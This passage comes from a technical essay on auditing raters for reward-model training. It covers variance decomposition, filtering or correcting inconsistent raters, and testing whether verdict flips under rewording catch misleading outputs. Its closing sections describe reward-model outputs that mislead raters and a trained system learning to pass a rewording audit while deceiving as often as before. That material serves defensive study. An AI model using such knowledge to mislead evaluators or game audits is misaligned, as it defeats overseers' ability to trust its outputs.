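| Output | The refrigerator answer is better than most | 225 |
| Rater | One rater scores everything high | 144 |
| Form | Answers in general gain from opening with the conclusion | 9 |
| Output × rater | One rater dislikes advice to repair things | 100 |
| Output × form | The refrigerator answer gains more than other answers from opening with its conclusion | 25 |
| Rater × form | One rater is unusually fond of conclusions that come first | 16 |
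| Remainder | The rater was tired, or skimmed | 225 |

The form part belongs in a report on the rater pool, while the output × form part could justify flagging a single output. The output × form variance of 25 means that the choice of version typically moves an output about 5 points up or down relative to other outputs. With 4,000 scores, the gap between the versions, averaged over all outputs, has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way after the laboratory has allowed for each rater's severity. The gap for one output rests on two groups of 20 raters, so its margin is about 11 points. About 61% of the observed variation in gaps between outputs is real, and with five raters per form the share falls to 28%.

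This design can't separate output × rater, which reflects raters' tastes, from the remainder, which is noise, because nobody judges an output twice. The laboratory should therefore add some unchanged repeats, but repeats alone are not enough. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that scoring the same responses again with the same AI judge can't reveal how much the wording of the instructions matters, because the wording stays fixed. In 200 simulated studies, a design that varied the phrasing estimated the size of the wording component correctly on average.

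Estimating the form part also requires more than two forms if the laboratory wants to generalise to others. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, each candidate wrote two essays, so the difference between tasks rested on a single comparison. Generalising to other raters likewise requires more than two raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared seven AI raters with two human ones, and a sample of two gives little information about how much human raters differ.

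"Form" must also mean the same thing for every output. Being in the first slot and opening with the conclusion both meet this condition, but free rewording does not. The second wording of one answer has nothing in common with the second wording of another, so all the variation between versions is specific to particular outputs. In the three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, average harm scores changed by 0, 1.1 and 14.9 points between wordings, and the average change of about 5 points describes none of them.

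Randomising and averaging do not reduce this part. Adding raters shrinks the output × rater part and the remainder, but an AI system produces one wording of its answer, so the 5-point effect of that wording stays in the average.

When a verdict is a choice instead of a score, the same parts add up to the log-odds of the choice. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) fits such a model to scores of 0 or 1, with a separate term for each combination of rater and scenario. Simpler models leave interactions out. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the log-odds of the next higher rating equal the text's quality, minus the rater's severity, minus the criterion's difficulty, minus a threshold for that step on the scale. This model can correct for strict raters but can't flag an output, because it has no term for a form helping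 one output more than another.

### What each result allows a laboratory to do

A report on the rater pool can lead a laboratory to redesign the task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing a 100-point scale with "acceptable or not" for routine greetings, splitting "high quality" into accuracy, completeness and clarity, and letting raters answer "unsure". The report can also change how much the laboratory trusts single verdicts. If raters reverse their verdicts on 32% of unchanged repeats, one verdict per pair is weak evidence about which answer the pool prefers.

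How much the form matters in general depends on its interactions as well as its average effect. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which tested AI systems under three styles of prompt, uses both to support its claim that prompts matter little. In our example, the form part is only 9, but adding its two interactions brings it to 50, so a report on the rater pool that gave only the 9 would be misleading.

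The third use is to weight raters. Ghafouri and colleagues propose combining each rater's consistency scores into a reliability score, then multiplying the rater's contribution to the training objective by that score. This could backfire, because it would give a rater who always picks the longer answer more influence than a careful rater who weighs cost against waste and changes verdicts on close pairs.

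A laboratory can't use a description of the rater pool to decide which verdicts to discard. Flagging a single output lets the laboratory send it to fresh raters or keep it out of the training data. A flag doesn't show that the original verdict was wrong, so reversing the label would be a mistake. Fresh raters need to judge under different conditions, for example with more time, a reference answer or relevant expertise, because a phrase that sways nearly everyone will also sway new raters who read the same text in the same way.

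Leaving flagged outputs out is simpler, but flips are most common on close pairs, so a laboratory that drops every output that flips will train on few close comparisons. Wu's experiments suggest that the labels on close pairs shape a reward model's preferences most.

Ghafouri and colleagues focus mainly on raters, but they also sketch an item flag in an appendix. They compute the share of raters who give an item the same verdict under two conditions, and suggest that the laboratory review, revise or exclude items whose share falls below a threshold. This would find questions on which people have no stable view, but they don't argue that it would find outputs that win by misleading people.

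### Removing inconsistent raters

The main evidence that pool-level diagnostics change anything comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed 18.6% of majority harm labels. The way they measured inconsistency makes this figure seem less impressive.

Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from equally large random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. The calculation uses no repeated items. A rater who scores every question about drugs 90 gets a lower ratio than one who scores a mild question 20 and a dangerous one 90. PluriHarms deliberately contains prompts of very different severity, so some of the measured inconsistency may come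 from raters distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones.

The scale may also favour strict raters. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for someone who uses only a narrow band of the scale, because both variances shrink in proportion. It doesn't correct for someone whose scores run into the top of the scale. In this simplified example, the strict rater adds 40 points to each of the lenient rater's scores, but can't go above 100:

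| Rater | Three prompts about weapons | Three harmless prompts without a theme | Variance within the theme | Variance of all six | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60, 80, 100 | 0, 20, 40 | 267 | 1,167 | 0.23 |
| Strict | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 80 | 0 | 533 | 0 |

The strict rater looks perfectly consistent only because her scores have reached the top of the scale. If the harmless prompts also shared a theme, her ratio on them would be 0.5 and her average ratio 0.25, about the same as the lenient rater's. The size of the artefact therefore depends on how many of the prompts with a theme score near the top. The AI models assigned a theme only where it was explicitly relevant, which probably left many harmless prompts without one. A bounded scale could therefore explain part of the correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score, and part of the 13-point gap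 between the two halves of the pool. An audit using exact repeats of prompts that both halves score near the middle could show how much.

The 18.6% seems to combine two results. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels from only the more consistent half gave different labels on 17 prompts, and panels from only the less consistent half gave different labels on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, and 28 of 150 is 18.7%, so the published percentage is probably the sum. If so, removing the less consistent half changed 17 labels, or about 11%.

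Removing raters at random would change some labels too. If 53 of 100 raters score a prompt above 50, the majority in a random half of them will go the other way about one time in five. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal. Because the half that their filter keeps is 13 points stricter than the half it removes, filtering will push borderline prompts toward "harmful" whether or not the remaining raters judge better. If some lenient raters think that less is harmful, filtering removes their opinion. It is also unknown whether the filtered labels train a better reward model.

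The same paper gives another reason to doubt that raters are the right thing to filter. In a model of 2,216 combinations of rater and theme, from 97 raters, differences between themes account for about half the variation in the ratio and differences between raters for about a ninth. Age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost nothing, so a laboratory couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent people when it recruits. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found something similar for the scores themselves. In two datasets of offensive or hateful comments, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own once the model gave every rater and every comment a separate baseline. Features of the text did, and so did a few combinations of rater and text features. For example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger ones'. Their method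 pulls small, uncertain effects toward zero, so rater traits may still have weak effects. But if themes and texts matter more than people, rewriting the questions on the worst themes is a better use of the audit than dismissing raters.

### Correcting raters instead of removing them

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) keeps every rater and adjusts for how each one uses the scale. It starts from a reward model trained on everyone's verdicts, then fits a line for each rater that converts the model's score into that person's score. The line's offset reflects how generous the rater is, and its slope reflects how strongly the rater reacts to differences. With few scores per rater these lines are unreliable, so the method pulls each one toward the pool's average. The weight on the rater's own data is τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is the variance between raters and *V* is the uncertainty in that rater's estimate.

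In our example, τ² is 144 for the offset, and one score has a noise variance of 325. If a rater's scores average 20 points above the pool's, the estimated offset is 14 points after five scores (*V* = 65) and 18 after twenty. On PRISM, the correction reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's held-out scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. On PluriHarms, it reduced the error by 9.7%. The reduction was still 7.6% when Raj fitted the lines to each rater's earlier scores and tested them on later ones, so how a person uses the scale is fairly stable. The correction helped from about five ratings per rater onward, but made predictions worse at around three.

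Most of the gain comes from correcting the offset, which alone gives 7.5%. The gain persists when the reward model's scores are shuffled so that they carry no information. The typical error is still 23 points, so knowing how generous a rater is does little to predict her verdict on a particular answer.

The correction left the share of pairs predicted correctly at 68.3%, which matters more to anyone who trains on comparisons. It couldn't change that share, because a rater who gives everything 12 extra points gives them to both answers. Raj also used the corrected model to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on them. Their accuracy on pairs from unseen raters rose by 8.8 and 12.9 points. The per-rater correction probably didn't cause this gain, because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two answers scores higher. The gain more likely came from replacing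 people's choices with the reward model's.

The method makes predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings furthest toward the average, and that these people may come disproportionately from under-represented groups. Filtering has a worse version of the same problem because it discards unusual raters altogether.

An audit could use the same arithmetic on rater × form. After a swap test, the laboratory could estimate each rater's lean toward the left slot, pull that estimate toward the pool's average, and allow for it when fitting the reward model. These corrections don't address output × form, because adjusting for each rater's habits can't separate an output that misleads every rater from a good one.

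### Do flips mark exploited verdicts?

Verdicts won by a misleading feature don't necessarily change more often than honest ones, though the case for flagging depends on it. In the table, a laboratory shows raters an output and then a rewording of it, and the two verdicts are independent. "Expected" flips are the average of the flips when each wording is repeated unchanged.

| Output | Approval, original | Approval, reworded | Flips | Expected flips | Excess |
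|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleads through a phrase that the rewording removes | 80% | 50% | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| Misleads in a way that survives rewording | 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Honest, and raters are evenly split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Honest, and clearly good | 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 |

A flag based on the raw flip rate would not distinguish the fragile deception from the honest close call. The most successful deception would have the lowest flip rate, because nearly everyone approves it every time. A flag based on the excess over baseline would catch the fragile deception but miss the successful one. Swapping positions would catch neither deception.

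None of the audits of human raters described so far compared flips with outputs known to mislead. A laboratory could do this by planting such outputs among honest ones:

1. It picks questions that experts can answer and ordinary raters can't easily check, such as whether a particular refrigerator fault is dangerous. Writers then produce sound answers and answers with a serious hidden fault, using different devices to win approval: a confident tone, an irrelevant citation, flattery, or a lot of correct but beside-the-point detail.
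2. A first group of raters judges the answers. The laboratory keeps the faulty ones that most raters approve, and matches each with a sound answer on a similar topic with about the same approval rate. Without this match, any difference in flips might only reflect how divided the raters were.
3. People who don't know which answers are faulty write the rewordings. They keep the false claims along with the true ones, since removing a falsehood would change the merits.
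4. New raters judge all the answers in the original form and in the changed forms, with unchanged repeats for a baseline.
5. The laboratory sets the flag's threshold so that it catches 5% of the sound answers and counts how many faulty ones it catches.

If the flag catches about 5% of the faulty answers too, it is no better than chance. By the formula for comparing two groups, detecting a catch rate of 25% would take 49 answers of each type. At 78 verdicts per answer, that is about 7,600 verdicts, which would cost some $2,900 at the ordinary rate. The laboratory should report the results for each device separately, because rewording might expose a confident tone but do nothing about irrelevant detail. The catch rate could also fall below 5%, in which case the flags would steer the laboratory away from the outputs it wants to find.

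Even a good result would be limited, because writers invent the planted faults and training may produce others. Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories has the same weakness. A second version could use questions whose answers the experts know and take the faulty answers from a system trained against a reward model.

### Training against the audit

If a laboratory uses the audit to filter training data, the system learns from the outputs that pass. Suppose that 1,000 outputs include 10 that mislead through a removable phrase and 10 that mislead in a way that survives rewording, and that the audit flags 8 of the first kind and none of the second. Twelve misleading outputs remain, and 10 of them survive rewording. If the next system learns from these and again produces 20 misleading outputs per 1,000, in the same proportions as those 12, about 17 of the 20 will survive rewording.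 The audit will then flag between 2 and 3 misleading outputs instead of 8, which looks like progress even though the system misleads as often as before.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use a proof and an experiment to study a closely related problem, attempts to remove a single bias from a reward model. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty on long answers. The average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalized model's score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the penalty would have looked successful in an evaluation that checked only length and multiple choice.

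They then prove that no score computed on a fixed audit dataset can reliably detect this. They construct four systems that have identical audit data before training, including the true quality of each output. Training removes the bias cleanly in the first, improves the second but pushes it toward another bias, shifts the bias in the third without improving anything, and overcorrects in the fourth. Measuring true quality and the other suspect features on outputs produced after training does distinguish the four cases. None of 30 published attempts to remove such biases reported the evidence needed to show success.

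Lamparth and colleagues write about repairing reward models, so applying their result to audits of human raters is an inference. But the two cases are similar in structure, because a laboratory that filters out verdicts that flip under rewording removes only one way for a model to win raters' approval, and the model is still under pressure to win it.

The first consequence is that audits should sample outputs from the latest system, as in the debate case. This doesn't always require a full training run. Lamparth and colleagues suggest also testing a repaired reward model by having it pick the best of several candidate answers, and checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). A laboratory could have raters judge these picks in several forms before training anything.

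Second, the laboratory should hold some forms back. It might use position swaps and one family of rewordings to filter data and weight raters, and use another family only to test the resulting system. If excess flips become less common only on the forms it used for filtering and weighting, the system has probably learned to pass the audit. If they become less common on the held-back forms too, the improvement is more likely to be real.

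The held-back forms have to differ in kind from the others. A system whose answers survive five paraphrases by one language model will probably survive a sixth by the same model. More useful held-back forms would include versions by human writers, versions cut to the bare claims, or a second verdict after the rater has read an expert's objections. The objections give the rater new information, so the second verdict tests whether her approval survives scrutiny instead of whether it is invariant. Once the laboratory has used a held-back form to decide what to train on, that form is no longer an independent test, and the laboratory needs a new one.

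Even then, the result applies only to the forms and features tested. Lamparth and colleagues write that their own, more demanding procedure can certify "no substitution within the measured panel", which does not rule out substitution involving unmeasured features.
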